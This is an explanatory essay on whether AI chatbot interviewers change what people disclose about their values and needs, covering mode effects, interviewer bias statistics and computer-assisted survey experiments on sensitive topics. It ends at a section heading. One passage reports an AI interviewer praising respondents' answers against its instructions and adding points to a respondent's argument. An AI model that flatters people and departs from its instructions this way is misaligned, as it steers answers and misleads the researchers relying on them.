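# Does an AI interviewer change what people reveal about their values and needs?

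## What an AI interviewer is and what it could change in an answer

An AI interviewer is a conversational system, usually a large language model, that asks a person questions and chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. Social scientists use these systems to hold open-ended interviews with hundreds or thousands of people, which would be very expensive with human interviewers. Companies use them to learn what customers want, and some AI companies use the answers to help decide how to build their models. These uses work best if people tell an AI roughly what they would tell anyone else, but there are reasons to doubt that they do.

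A bookkeeper with two small children might answer the question "What do you most want from AI?" differently depending on how she is asked. If a researcher asks in person, she might say AI should help doctors catch cancer earlier, because she wants to seem concerned with more than her own work. On a web form with a list of hopes, she might tick "saving time at work", which is true and near the top. If a chatbot asks, she might first answer "help with invoices". When it asks what she would do with the hours she saved, she might type that she would be home before her children are asleep, then add a few lines about her marriage because the chatbot seems interested. None of these answers would be a lie, but a company trying to build what she wants would build something different in response to each.

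Survey researchers call the way people receive questions and give answers the *mode*. It can be a person face to face or by phone, a paper or web form, a recorded voice, or an AI. A *mode effect* is a difference in answers caused by the mode rather than by who answered. In real surveys, the two can be hard to separate. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov and had them pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was picked by 48%. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Only 9.4% gave an answer whose main theme was fixing any of the world's large problems, including disease.

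That gap cannot count as a mode effect, because the two groups and the questions they were asked also differed. A cross-section of Americans was asked about hopes in general and had three picks from a list. Claude users from 159 countries were asked what AI would do "for you", and each answer was later put into a single category. Mode may have contributed to the gap, but this comparison can't show how much. To isolate its effect, researchers have to assign people to modes at random and hold everything else constant, which is difficult because modes tend to differ in several ways at once. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people in Germany to spoken or typed AI interviews about migration. They warn that the two versions also differed in the underlying model, the interface and whether either side could interrupt.

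### How a language-model interviewer works

Most systems start from an interview guide, much like a human interviewer's, that lists the topics, the main questions in order, and some suggested follow-ups. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that is good to learn from because it gives each job to a separate instance of a language model.

The researcher writes the main questions and can fix their wording, so that everybody gets the same ones verbatim and in the same order. The freedom lies in what happens between them. Once a person has answered a main question, a probing model receives the transcript, the relevant part of the guide and any suggested follow-ups, and writes a *probe*: a further question that asks for more detail, a reason or a clarification. Other instances of the model make yes-or-no decisions that steer the interview:

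- Before each main question, has the person already answered it? If so, a rewording model can adapt it. A general question about using AI at work might become a question about the writing tasks that the person mentioned earlier.
- Before each probe, has the person refused to answer? If so, the system moves on.
- After each probe, have there been enough follow-ups on this question? If so, it also moves on.

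Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, used a version of this system to interview university students about asking for academic help. Each section of their guide starts with a yes-or-no question (can you think of a time when you needed help and got it?), followed by six open questions, each with a limit on probes. The limit is five for "How did you get help?" and one for a question about the student's general reasons for seeking help. An interview that uses every probe has 44 questions, and seven of the twenty AI interviews reached that total, so the researchers' limits partly determined how hard the AI pressed people. The researchers also set the deciding model to vary its output as little as possible but let the probing model vary somewhat from run to run, so two students who typed the same sentence could have received different probes.

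A simpler design gives one model a single long prompt and has it run the whole interview. Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) used this design in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, an earlier study with the same main title. They gave GPT-4 a role, a questionnaire and rules from the literature on human interviewing. The rules told it to ask one question at a time, avoid suggesting answers or passing judgement, follow up on anything surprising or unclear, and occasionally restate what the person had said to check that it had understood. The model decided when to probe and when to move on.

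A result about "an AI interviewer" is a result about a particular model with a particular prompt and limits, and changing any of these could change what people say. *SparkMe* (2026) limited one single-model interviewer, used as a comparison, to 72 turns in runs with simulated respondents because it had no way to end the conversation itself. Shortly before the fieldwork for their 2026 study, Wuttke and colleagues tried the newly released GPT-5 with prompts they had tested on GPT-4o. The new interviewer lost focus and asked so many probes that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o.

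*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setup for AI voice interviews. Speech recognition turns the person's words into text, a language model decides what to reply, and a synthetic voice speaks the reply. The first step loses tone, so the model receives a bitter "fine" and a cheerful one as the same word. Live transcription also gets roughly one word in nine wrong, according to figures the paper cites. These errors do little harm to a yes-or-no answer but more to a long account of what somebody cares about.

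### How a conversation can bend an answer

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others. The bookkeeper's remark about cancer is a mild case. *Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with whatever a question or an interviewer suggests. The two can have opposite effects, as when a person agrees to something unflattering because agreeing is easier than explaining.

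An AI interviewer can invite both. In the 2024 study by Wuttke and colleagues, the model occasionally praised what people said, against its instructions, and called one definition of politics "quite insightful". A student observing an interview noted that the AI did not seem neutral and added points to the respondent's argument. This shows that such behavior happens, but five AI interviews are too few to estimate how often. The human interviewers, who were also students, more often made the opposite mistake of suggesting answers. People can learn from praise which kind of answer is welcome, and may lean that way in their next one.

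Having an interviewer restate an answer and ask whether it has understood is a sensible rule, but it can lead to acquiescence because the easiest reply is yes. Suppose the chatbot tells the bookkeeper that time with her children seems to matter most to her. She may never have ranked it above everything else, but to disagree she would have to work out what does rank first and say that it isn't her children.

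### Disclosure and candour

Much of the enthusiasm for AI interviewers comes from the observation that people tell them a lot. *Disclosure* is how much personal or sensitive information a person gives, whether or not it is true. *Candour* is how closely a stated answer matches what the person believes, wants or did. More disclosure does not necessarily mean more candour, though it is easy to read it that way.

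Suppose an AI interviewer asks a man whether he wants AI systems to tell him when he is wrong. He could answer, "Not really, it annoys me." This short answer reveals little about his life, but it is accurate. Or he could write three paragraphs about a father who never admitted a mistake, the damage this did to the family, and how he has prized honest criticism ever since. Every detail about the father may be true, and the man may well believe what he says about himself. But if he closes the window whenever a chatbot corrects him, the long answer describes the person he would like to be, and a developer who relied on it would misjudge how much correction he will tolerate.

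The second answer would score far higher than the first on both word count and rated intimacy. Guven and colleagues use answer length as one of their measures, but concede that it may reflect verbosity as much as depth.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that disclosure and self-flattery can rise together. Rhim and colleagues, in *Application of humanization to survey chatbots* (2022), gave 59 adolescents of middle-school age either a plain survey chatbot or one that introduced itself, addressed them by name, adapted the speed of its replies and echoed their answers. Those who used the second chatbot disclosed more about themselves, but their answers also showed more social desirability bias. The sample was small and young, and because the second chatbot combined all four features, the experiment could not separate their effects. Still, the result is enough to rule out treating disclosure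 as a measure of candour.

Researchers can verify some answers with a *record check*, which compares what people say with an independent record, such as a bill or a medical file. No such record exists for what a person finds important, so researchers who ask about values have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether answers become more flattering to the respondent when the mode changes, or whether they match what people later do.

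### Values and needs

*Values* here are what a person considers important. *Needs* are what a person requires, which may differ from what they ask for. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for a finished essay may need practice writing one.

Forms record people's positions better than the values behind them. Wuttke and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary people who give the same anti-immigration score on a survey scale. One has recently struggled to find a flat and is thinking about housing. Another likes his immigrant colleagues and draws his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third, when probed, turns out to have absorbed the position from her family without much thought. Any policy meant to respect their values would have to treat them differently, but the score doesn't show how their values differ. A fixed list of options can also suggest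 ideas that people didn't already have.

Follow-up questions can draw out more than a rating scale can, but the answers can be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic has described its interviewer as a step towards understanding the ["wants and needs"] of its users, some of whom began by talking about productivity and then, when asked what it would make possible, talked about time with their families. Perhaps the follow-up uncovered what they had wanted all along. Or perhaps a question about their deeper hopes prompted them to give an answer that sounded worthier than productivity. A third possibility is *reactivity*, in which asking about an opinion changes it. In this case, they had no settled view until the question led them to form one. The transcript would look much the same in each case. A want that persists after follow-up questions also isn't necessarily a need, since someone who hopes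 to be home by six might need a different job more than a better email assistant.

### Against a human, and against a form

The question of whether an AI interviewer gets franker answers can refer to two different comparisons, which can have opposite results. People often ask it without saying which comparison they mean.

An AI interviewer replaces the person who would otherwise ask the questions. According to survey research cited by Wuttke and colleagues in 2024, an interviewer's presence tends to make respondents more engaged but also more likely to give socially desirable answers. Tirumala and colleagues cite related research suggesting that people may be more forthcoming on sensitive topics under *self-administration*, where they answer without an interviewer present, on paper, on a screen or to a recording. If talking to an AI feels like filling in a form, respondents should feel less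 social pressure.

Unlike a form, an AI interviewer can greet people, remember their last answer and react to it. To the extent that people respond to this behaviour as they would to a person's, they should feel more social pressure than they do with a form. Consistent with this, Rhim and colleagues found that a more human-like chatbot drew more flattering answers. People could therefore answer an AI interviewer more frankly than they would a human but less frankly than they would a web form.

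People's preferences show the same split. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that participants rated a chatbot well above a survey but preferred an interview with a human to the chatbot. Enjoying an interview doesn't show that someone was candid in it, since a person may most enjoy the conversation in which they came off best. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human about topics like personal finances and crime. But in the first wave of that survey, no respondent was more comfortable with the AI, so everyone in that wave's majority was equally comfortable with either.

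Each comparison also involves choices that are easy to miss about what the AI is compared with. A "human interviewer" may be a stranger in the living room or, as in the experiment by Guven and colleagues, someone typing in the next room through the same chat window that the AI used. The second arrangement comes closer to isolating the effect of who is asking, but it removes the face and voice, through which a human interviewer would normally have much of their influence. Different human interviewers also draw different answers. Respondents' beliefs about who is interviewing them matter too. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot when they thought it was a person, which counts against the idea that people open up to a machine simply because it is a machine.

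Forms also differ in whether they give people boxes to tick or an empty field to write in. An experiment that compares an AI interviewer with an empty field tests what conversation adds. If the form has boxes instead, the experiment also changes whether people have to find their own words.

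## Why people might answer a machine differently

An AI interviewer can change an answer only by changing something the respondent does between reading the question and replying. Survey researchers usually divide this process into four stages: understanding the question (comprehension), recalling relevant facts (retrieval), working out an answer from them (judgment) and reporting it (response). The psychologist Roger Tourangeau described these stages in the 1980s in an essay in *Background Papers* (by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues), and later developed them with Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski in the book *The psychology of survey response*.

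Tourangeau's example is a question about whether you have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people count back fourteen days, while others count this calendar week and the last. Two similar visits may have merged into one in memory. Someone who remembers a visit but not its date has to guess whether it falls inside the period. Someone who remembers everything may still leave out an embarrassing visit, or invent one to avoid disappointing the interviewer. People don't always interpret the question, remember, judge and answer in that order, and some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question.

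An AI interviewer could affect any of these stages. When the bookkeeper reads "What do you most want from AI?", she has to decide whether it means for herself or for the world, and an AI can tell her. Such help can improve answers. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) report in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* that several studies found less bias in answers to complex questions when interviewers used a conversational style rather than a standardized one. But earlier conversation also changes how people interpret a question. Tourangeau describes studies in which people answered a general question about their happiness differently depending on whether a question about their marriage came first. One explanation is that people who have just discussed their marriage take the general question to be about the rest of their lives.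 If an AI chooses its questions based on previous answers, respondents may interpret the same question differently because they were asked different questions before it.

Retrieval depends on cues, and every probe is a cue. If the AI asks what the bookkeeper would do with a free hour, she will think of her evenings. According to Effortmark's *Book review*, the book also counts filling in missing details as part of retrieval, so when asked for more detail, she may reconstruct some of it rather than remember it. At the judgment stage, being asked for a reason can make her weigh things she would not otherwise have considered. At the response stage, what she decides to type depends on who she thinks she is talking to.

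The stages show where an answer can change but explain less about why. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts that the cognitive approach neglected motivation and the social side of interviews. Several competing explanations cover these factors, and they make different predictions.

### Embarrassment and exposure

The simplest reason people may be more candid with a machine is that it can't think less of them. This would matter almost entirely at the response stage, when respondents know the answer and are deciding whether to give it. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), a review of the survey evidence, concludes that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. If embarrassment is what matters, an AI should have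 its largest advantage over a human interviewer on questions with an awkward answer, and only among people for whom that answer is true. It should not affect answers to neutral questions, such as whether someone owns a bicycle. An equally large gap on neutral questions would count against this explanation, as would a finding that people make awkward admissions to human and AI interviewers equally often.

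Questions about values rarely require people to admit something as embarrassing as drug use, so an AI interviewer's advantage in getting candid answers may be smaller for these questions. It could still have some advantage, since a man might be ashamed to tell a person that he wants an AI to keep his mother company so that he can visit her less.

A chatbot produces a transcript, so someone who doesn't care what the chatbot thinks may still wonder who will read the conversation, whether the company will train on it, and whether an employer or a court could get hold of it. This worry should make people less candid, and the effect should depend more on what happens to the data than on how human the interviewer seems. Changing the company's name on the screen or promising to delete the transcript should therefore change the answers, but replacing a synthetic face with plain text should not. Researchers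 could test this by promising deletion to a random half of respondents. If the people who believed the promise answered just like the others, the worry would have little effect on their answers.

Embarrassment and exposure push in opposite directions, so if a study finds no difference between an AI and a human interviewer, perhaps neither matters, or perhaps both do and they roughly cancel out. An experiment that varies only who asks the questions can't show which explanation is right.

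### Computers as social actors

The hope that people will feel less judged by an AI assumes that they treat it as a machine. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, argued that they often don't. His thesis is known as CASA, after his 1992 talk *Computers Are Social Actors*. In the talk, he reported experiments in which people who knew computers well still used social rules to evaluate them, such as giving more weight to praise from others than to self-praise. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call this behaviour mindless because people apply the rules without thinking about whether they fit. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that people did this even when they explicitly denied that computers deserved social treatment. Byron Reeves and Nass's evolutionary explanation is that people react automatically to social behaviour from any source because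 only living things behaved socially for nearly all of human history.

If that is right, telling respondents that they are talking to software won't remove the social pressure, and the pressure should grow as designers give the software a name, a voice, a face or a memory. Researchers call the feeling that somebody is there *social presence*. In *Social Presence in Online Surveys*, Schmidt-Catran and Hörstermann expected it to make respondents skip fewer questions but give more socially desirable answers. The thesis would be doubtful if a much more human-like interviewer drew answers that were no more socially desirable than those given to a plain one.

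*Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) reports that making a web questionnaire seem more human had little effect on people's answers. The study randomly gave 3,047 web users one of six versions, which showed at several points a photograph of a male researcher, a photograph of a female researcher or just the study's logo. Half of the versions used impersonal language, while the others used the first person, addressed people by name and occasionally repeated their earlier answers back to them. People averaged 3.27 with the impersonal wording and 3.30 with the friendlier wording on a 0-to-7 index of embarrassing answers, and 7.87 and 7.83 on a 16-point scale of social desirability. The only expected effect that appeared was on attitudes to gender roles, which were slightly more egalitarian when people saw the woman's photograph than when they saw the man's. People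 may have been answering politely, or the woman's picture may simply have brought women to mind.

Rhim and colleagues got more flattering answers with similar touches, but the web survey had about fifty times as many respondents, which is a good reason to give it more weight. However, it was a questionnaire with photographs, and respondents couldn't converse with it. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger also suspect that students in a laboratory, who know they are in an experiment, look for cues that people filling in a survey at home ignore. If so, much of the original evidence for CASA may overstate what happens in real surveys.

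An interviewer's face may affect disclosure more than friendly wording does. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* reports a laboratory experiment with 235 people in which respondents disclosed more on most of the relevant questions to a recorded voice alone than to an animated face using the same voice. This fits the prediction that pressure returns as a machine becomes more humanlike, but it doesn't show whether a typed conversation with no face also brings that pressure back.

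There is also some doubt about whether the thesis still holds. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the best-known experiment, on politeness to computers, with 132 people and found no effect. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, but also raises the possibility that participants now assume all computers are connected and so were polite to both machines in the experiment. In any case, a desktop program written to avoid the word "I" has little in common with a chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that CASA will hold for language models, because they are still emerging and provide richer social cues. The replication casts more doubt on the claim that the social reaction is automatic and doesn't fade with experience than on whether CASA applies to chatbots.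 If novelty is part of the reason people react socially, a result from somebody's first AI interview may not hold for their twentieth. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which partly replicated a 2019 study, found that a human-like style still increased social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than before.

The broadest comparison, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), pooled experiments in which people interacted with a human or with an artificial agent that performed equally well. Agents felt less socially present than humans, by 0.28 standard deviations. Yet in the nine studies that measured self-disclosure, people revealed about as much to agents as to humans (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21). This counts against the idea that people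 open up simply because they feel that nobody is there. However, it is weak evidence about candour, and the literature search ended in February 2024, too early to include most work on language-model interviewers.

Zhou and colleagues also describe an alternative to CASA, the Threshold Model of Social Influence. According to this model, people's automatic reactions are the same whether they believe they are dealing with a person or a program, but their deliberate reactions are stronger when they believe it is a person. Deciding whether to admit something is usually deliberate, so respondents could thank a chatbot out of habit and still feel free to tell it what they wouldn't tell a stranger. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by keeping the conversation identical and changing only whether respondents are told that a human or an AI is asking. The results would count against the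 threshold model if this label changed automatic reactions as much as admissions, and would favour CASA if it changed neither.

### Effort, rapport and the next question

People also differ in how hard they try. Answering a survey properly takes work, and many respondents settle for the first acceptable answer, which survey researchers call *satisficing*. An interviewer that remembers what they said a minute ago may make the work seem more worthwhile. In the 2026 study by Wuttke and colleagues, respondents knew that the interviewer was artificial and still rated it above the midpoint of the scale for friendliness, clarity, impartiality and motivation. If rapport increases effort, answers should become more specific on dull questions as well as embarrassing ones, and fewer people should skip questions. It would be evidence against this explanation if people liked a chatbot but gave it answers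 no more specific than those they typed into an empty text field.

People may not try as hard for an AI as for a person. Zhou and colleagues found that people behaved about 0.65 standard deviations less generously towards agents than towards humans, for example by sharing less money in games. Answering a stranger's questions carefully is partly a favour, so respondents may take less care for a machine, although sharing money in a game is quite different from answering a survey. Rapport may also fade. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks and each time rated it less likeable and the relationship less intimate.

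Even someone who feels no embarrassment, trusts the company and tries hard can give a different answer depending on what the AI asks next. Human interviewers have this effect too. Schnell and Kreuter (2005), in *Separating interviewer and sampling point effects*, analysed a survey about fear of crime, a subject on which people from the same neighbourhood might be expected to answer alike. For most questions, sharing an interviewer made answers more alike than sharing a neighbourhood did. They attribute this to respondents having no firmly anchored view of the subject, which left interviewers room to draw out different interpretations. People probably also lack firmly anchored views about what they want from AI.

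This kind of steering is fairly easy to detect because it can't affect what a person says before the first probe. If people's first answers to an AI differ from answers on a form as much as their later answers do, something else is responsible. Researchers can also randomly assign respondents to two chatbots that differ only in their probing instructions. If both groups end up with the same spread of answers, the probes are not steering them much. When a probe leads someone to form a new opinion, steering has become reactivity, and the new answer may be fully candid.

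### What one interviewer does to a large sample

A simple model shows which of these influences a large sample can remove:

answer = true value + mode bias + interviewer effect + noise

The *mode bias* is the average amount by which a mode shifts everyone's answers. The *interviewer effect* is the additional shift caused by a particular interviewer, which averages zero across all the interviewers who might have done the job. Noise is everything accidental, such as a misread word. People with no settled view may not have a "true value", but the model still helps show what averages out.

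With human interviewers, the interviewer effect makes a survey less precise than its size suggests. Suppose that *k* interviewers conduct *m* interviews each, so that there are *n* = *km* answers. Call the total variance of the answers σ², and let ρ be the share of it that comes from differences between interviewers, as in University of Michigan's *Interviewer Design Effect*. Averaging divides the rest of the variance by *n*, because every respondent is a fresh draw. It divides the interviewers' share only by *k*, because there are only *k* interviewers. The variance of the survey's average is therefore

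ρσ²/*k* + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

Replacing *k* with *n*/*m* gives

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The part outside the square brackets is the variance with no interviewer effects, and the part inside is the *design effect*, the factor by which interviewers inflate that variance. If each interviewer does 50 interviews and 2% of the variance comes from interviewers (ρ = 0.02), the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A survey of 1,000 people then has the precision of one with about 505.

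That value of ρ is realistic. *The anchoring method* reports average values between 0.002 and 0.02 in nine telephone surveys that Groves and Magilavy studied in 1986, which gives design effects from 1.10 to 1.98 when each interviewer does 50 interviews. For some physical measurements ρ is around 0.30, and the design effect is about 15. But Groves and Magilavy's own paper, *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, found that estimates for single surveys were unstable with only 30 to 40 interviewers per survey, so it pooled results across questions and surveys to make them more reliable.

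If one AI with one prompt conducts every interview, the data contain no differences between interviewers, so nobody can estimate ρ from them. One benefit is that no respondent gets a pushier interviewer than another by chance. But the AI still has an interviewer effect. Because that effect is the same in every answer, it adds to the mode bias, and conducting more interviews won't average it out.

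The table is for a yes-or-no question to which half the population would truthfully answer yes, asked by an AI whose manner and probes raise the share who say yes by 3 percentage points. It shows the usual 95% margin of sampling error and the root mean square error, which is the typical total error once the bias is included.

| Interviews | Sampling margin (points) | Typical total error (points) |
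|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 3.0 |
| 80,000 | ±0.35 | 3.0 |

Going from 1,000 interviews to 80,000 makes the margin of error about nine times smaller but barely changes the actual error, so the result can be more misleading. With 1,000 interviews, a result of 53% would have a range of roughly 50% to 56%, which just includes the true value. With 80,000, about the size of Anthropic's study of Claude users, the range would be 52.65% to 53.35%, which excludes it.

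The 3 points are an assumption, but the telephone surveys suggest that the figure is not unreasonably large. On a question that splits people evenly, ρ = 0.02 means that individual interviewers' effects have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and ρ = 0.002 means about 2. In the first case, the average effect of a team of 20 interviewers has a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. A project with a single AI interviewer can't reduce its effect by averaging. That effect could well be smaller than a typical person's if the AI's designers have tested the prompt carefully, but researchers can't tell from the interviews alone whether it is.

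Letting human interviewers explain and rephrase difficult questions may reduce bias, but researchers have worried that it also makes interviewers differ more from one another. West and colleagues set out to test whether this tradeoff exists. When one AI conducts every interview, there is no variation between interviewers, but any peculiarity in how it explains a question affects every answer.

Adding respondents won't remove an interviewer's influence on their answers, but adding a second interviewer can help reveal it. If researchers randomly assign some people to a different model or prompt, a gap between the groups would show that at least one interviewer is influencing answers. Two models may still influence answers in the same direction, especially if their developers trained them on similar data and to be similarly agreeable. Assigning some people to a human interviewer or a form gives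 a more independent comparison, but it can show only that the answers differ, not which are closer to the truth.

A bias that is the same for everybody cancels out when researchers compare groups. If the AI adds 3 percentage points to both parents' and non-parents' results, the difference between them is still right. But follow-up questions that adapt to the respondent can bias some groups more than others. Suppose a study interviews 40,000 parents and 40,000 non-parents, and the same share of each group wants AI to give them more time at home. If the AI asks about family whenever someone mentions a child, it might add 5 points to that share among parents and 1 point among non-parents. The average bias is still 3 points, but the study now also reports a 4-point difference between the groups that doesn't exist. The margin of error on that difference is only about 0.7 points, so the false finding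 would look statistically reliable.

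## Computers against human interviewers: experiments on sensitive facts

Embarrassment is the easiest of these explanations to test, because governments have long needed honest answers to embarrassing questions. During the AIDS epidemic, health agencies needed to know how many people injected drugs or had many sexual partners, and they had good reason to doubt what people told interviewers. Turner, Ku and colleagues (*Science*, 1998) cite an estimate that face-to-face interviews had captured only 35% of abortions in the United States. In sex surveys, men consistently report more opposite-sex partners than women do, although the two totals must match in any closed population.

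Portable computers let respondents answer questions without going through the interviewer. The interviewer still visits, but hands the respondent a laptop. The respondent reads each question on the screen, or hears a recording of it through headphones, and presses a key to answer.

### Handing over the laptop

Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, compared this arrangement with an ordinary interview. They randomly sampled homes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and assigned each one to one of three modes before interviewers visited. In the first, the interviewer read the questions aloud and typed in the answers. In the second, respondents read the same questions on the screen and typed their own answers. In the third, they also heard a recorded voice read the questions through headphones. Of 643 eligible adults aged 18 to 45, 57% took part, at almost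 the same rate in each mode. The analysis covers 339 of these participants.

| Share who reported it | Interviewer asks | Screen only | Screen and headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used marijuana | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Ever used cocaine | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Oral sex in the past five years | 51.5% | 64.6% | 75.3% |
| Anal sex in the past five years | 4.8% | 9.8% | 20.2% |

With only about a hundred people in each column, the differences in the cocaine figures could be due to chance, but those in the other three rows are statistically significant. The same field staff handled both the interviewer and plain-screen versions, which makes that comparison more reliable than the study's small size suggests. The headphone version needed faster laptops, which Tourangeau and Smith gave to eight interviewers who did only headphone interviews in the original fieldwork, so part of that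 column's lead may be due to those interviewers.

The questions about sexual partners are more informative than the drug questions because they allow a rough check on accuracy. If an interviewer's presence makes men exaggerate and women understate, privacy should lower the men's numbers and raise the women's. The results roughly fit that prediction. Men who answered on the plain screen reported 46% fewer partners over the past year than men who answered to an interviewer, while women reported 48% more. The lifetime differences were smaller, at 10% fewer for men and 24% more for women. Men's answers were therefore probably more accurate in the more private mode, even though they reported fewer partners.

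This pattern was not statistically significant by itself. It appeared mainly among people who had just read a few disapproving statements, such as one calling casual sex unwise and often dangerous. In that group, the gap between the sexes was widest with an interviewer and disappeared when people answered on their own. Among people who had read permissive statements instead, having an interviewer made little difference. How much an interviewer inhibits people therefore seems to depend on what the conversation has led them to think the interviewer approves of.

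The experiment also varied the answer options, which affected the number of partners people reported for the past year more than the interview mode did. Some people chose from a list that ran from 0 to "5 or more", and others from a list that went up to "100 or more". Anyone who chose a range then gave an exact number. People reported an average of 1.4 partners with the low list and 3.4 with the high one, while the averages for the three modes ranged only from 1.9 to 2.3.

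### Is it the computer, or the absence of a person?

People who answer questions on a laptop instead of to an interviewer are both using a computer and answering alone. Tourangeau and Smith describe an experiment by Jobe and colleagues that separated the two. About 1,000 women in Chicago either answered an interviewer or answered alone, with the questionnaire on paper or on a computer. Using a computer made little difference, but answering alone clearly increased reporting, especially of sexual behaviour.

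The best-known experiment in this field compared questionnaires completed on a computer and on paper. In the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 boys and young men aged 15 to 19 to answer on a computer, with headphones and a keyboard, or on a paper form. Both groups filled in the questionnaire themselves, so the results are not evidence about human interviewers. According to *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (Portner, 1998), 5.5% of the computer group reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5% of the paper group. The shares were 6% and 3.3% for using crack cocaine in the past year, and 12% and 8% for carrying a gun in the past month. The two groups gave similar answers about less stigmatised behaviour.

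These ratios are large, but some are based on very few people. Only a fifth of the sample got the paper form, so 1.5% of that group is about five boys. One of the researchers, Laura Lindberg, suggested that answers stored in a computer feel less likely to be read than answers on paper. Portner also mentions that paper is harder for boys who read poorly, so comprehension might explain part of the difference.

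Another school-age sample gave the opposite result. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* describes 368 Minnesota adolescents who answered questions about drugs, sex, crime and abuse in 1996. Students who answered on paper admitted to more than those who used computers, and the computer users who sat very close to other students admitted to the least. In a crowded computer room, a neighbour can read a screen more easily than a sheet of paper. The two studies suggest that what people admit depends on how visible their answers are, and that a computer helps only where it hides those answers better than the alternative does.

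### Why more admissions need not mean more truth

Nearly all of these studies assume that people hide embarrassing facts, so that whichever mode draws more admissions must be the more accurate. The assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose a share *p* of people have really done something. Of these, a share *s* admit it. Of everyone else, a share *f* wrongly say that they have done it too. The survey then reports

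*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose 10% of people have used a drug and 60% of them admit it to an interviewer. If nobody else claims to have used it, the survey reports 6%. If a computer version reports 9%, perhaps 90% of users are now admitting it, or perhaps users are as reticent as before and 3.3% of non-users have pressed the wrong key or misunderstood the question. Either way, the total is closer to the true 10%, but in the second case a third of the people recorded as users have never used the drug. For rare behaviours, such as those with the largest ratios among the adolescent boys, even a little carelessness could produce a large proportional increase.

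*Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* reports on 139 women and 259 men, recruited near Mombasa, Kenya, for an HIV trial, who answered the same questions by computer, through headphones, and face to face. Many of the answers fit the usual pattern of people disclosing more to a computer. Among men, 10.8% told the computer that they had injected drugs, against 2.3% who told an interviewer, and 8.9% told the computer that they had been raped, against 3.9% face to face. But 49.3% of the women told the computer that they had paid for sex, against 5.8% face to face. Many participants were sex workers, so these women probably confused paying with being paid. The computer also recorded less of the behaviour that qualified people for the trial, including sex work. Participants may have exaggerated this behaviour to the staff recruiting them, which would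 make the computer's lower figures more accurate, or they may have misheard these questions too.

Researchers can check for this problem indirectly by adding questions that nobody has a reason to lie about. If a new mode increases "yes" answers to those too, it is probably producing errors. It is therefore reassuring that Turner and colleagues got similar answers across modes on less stigmatised behaviour. A record check is stronger because it shows who is telling the truth, so researchers can measure *s* and *f* separately.

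Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, checked recent graduates' answers against their university records. They randomly assigned the graduates to answer questions about their time at university by telephone with a human interviewer, by telephone with a recorded voice, or on a website. Some questions concerned facts a graduate might not want to admit, such as poor grades, and others concerned achievements. Because the records showed which answers were false, such as denying a failing grade, the researchers did not have to assume that more reported failures meant more accurate answers.

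The graduates gave the most reports of sensitive information and the most accurate answers on the web, followed by the recorded voice and then the human interviewer. On this question at least, the usual assumption was right, and the additional admissions were mostly true. The graduates' own records also affected whether they found a question sensitive, as the embarrassment explanation predicts.

The records also covered people who never answered, so the researchers could tell whether a mode had changed people's answers or only changed who answered. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* analyses an alumni survey of the same design, in which staff first reached people by telephone and then switched some of them to the website or the recorded voice. Some people dropped out at the switch. For some questions, the error from losing them cancelled the gain in accuracy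 among those who stayed, so more truthful answers did not give a more accurate picture of the population.

Even so, this is the best evidence in the section, because it links a more private mode to correct answers. Its main limitation is that grades are only mildly embarrassing, and graduates had little to lose by admitting to a bad one years later. The proportion of extra admissions may well differ when the question is about crime.

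### Why the reviews seem to disagree

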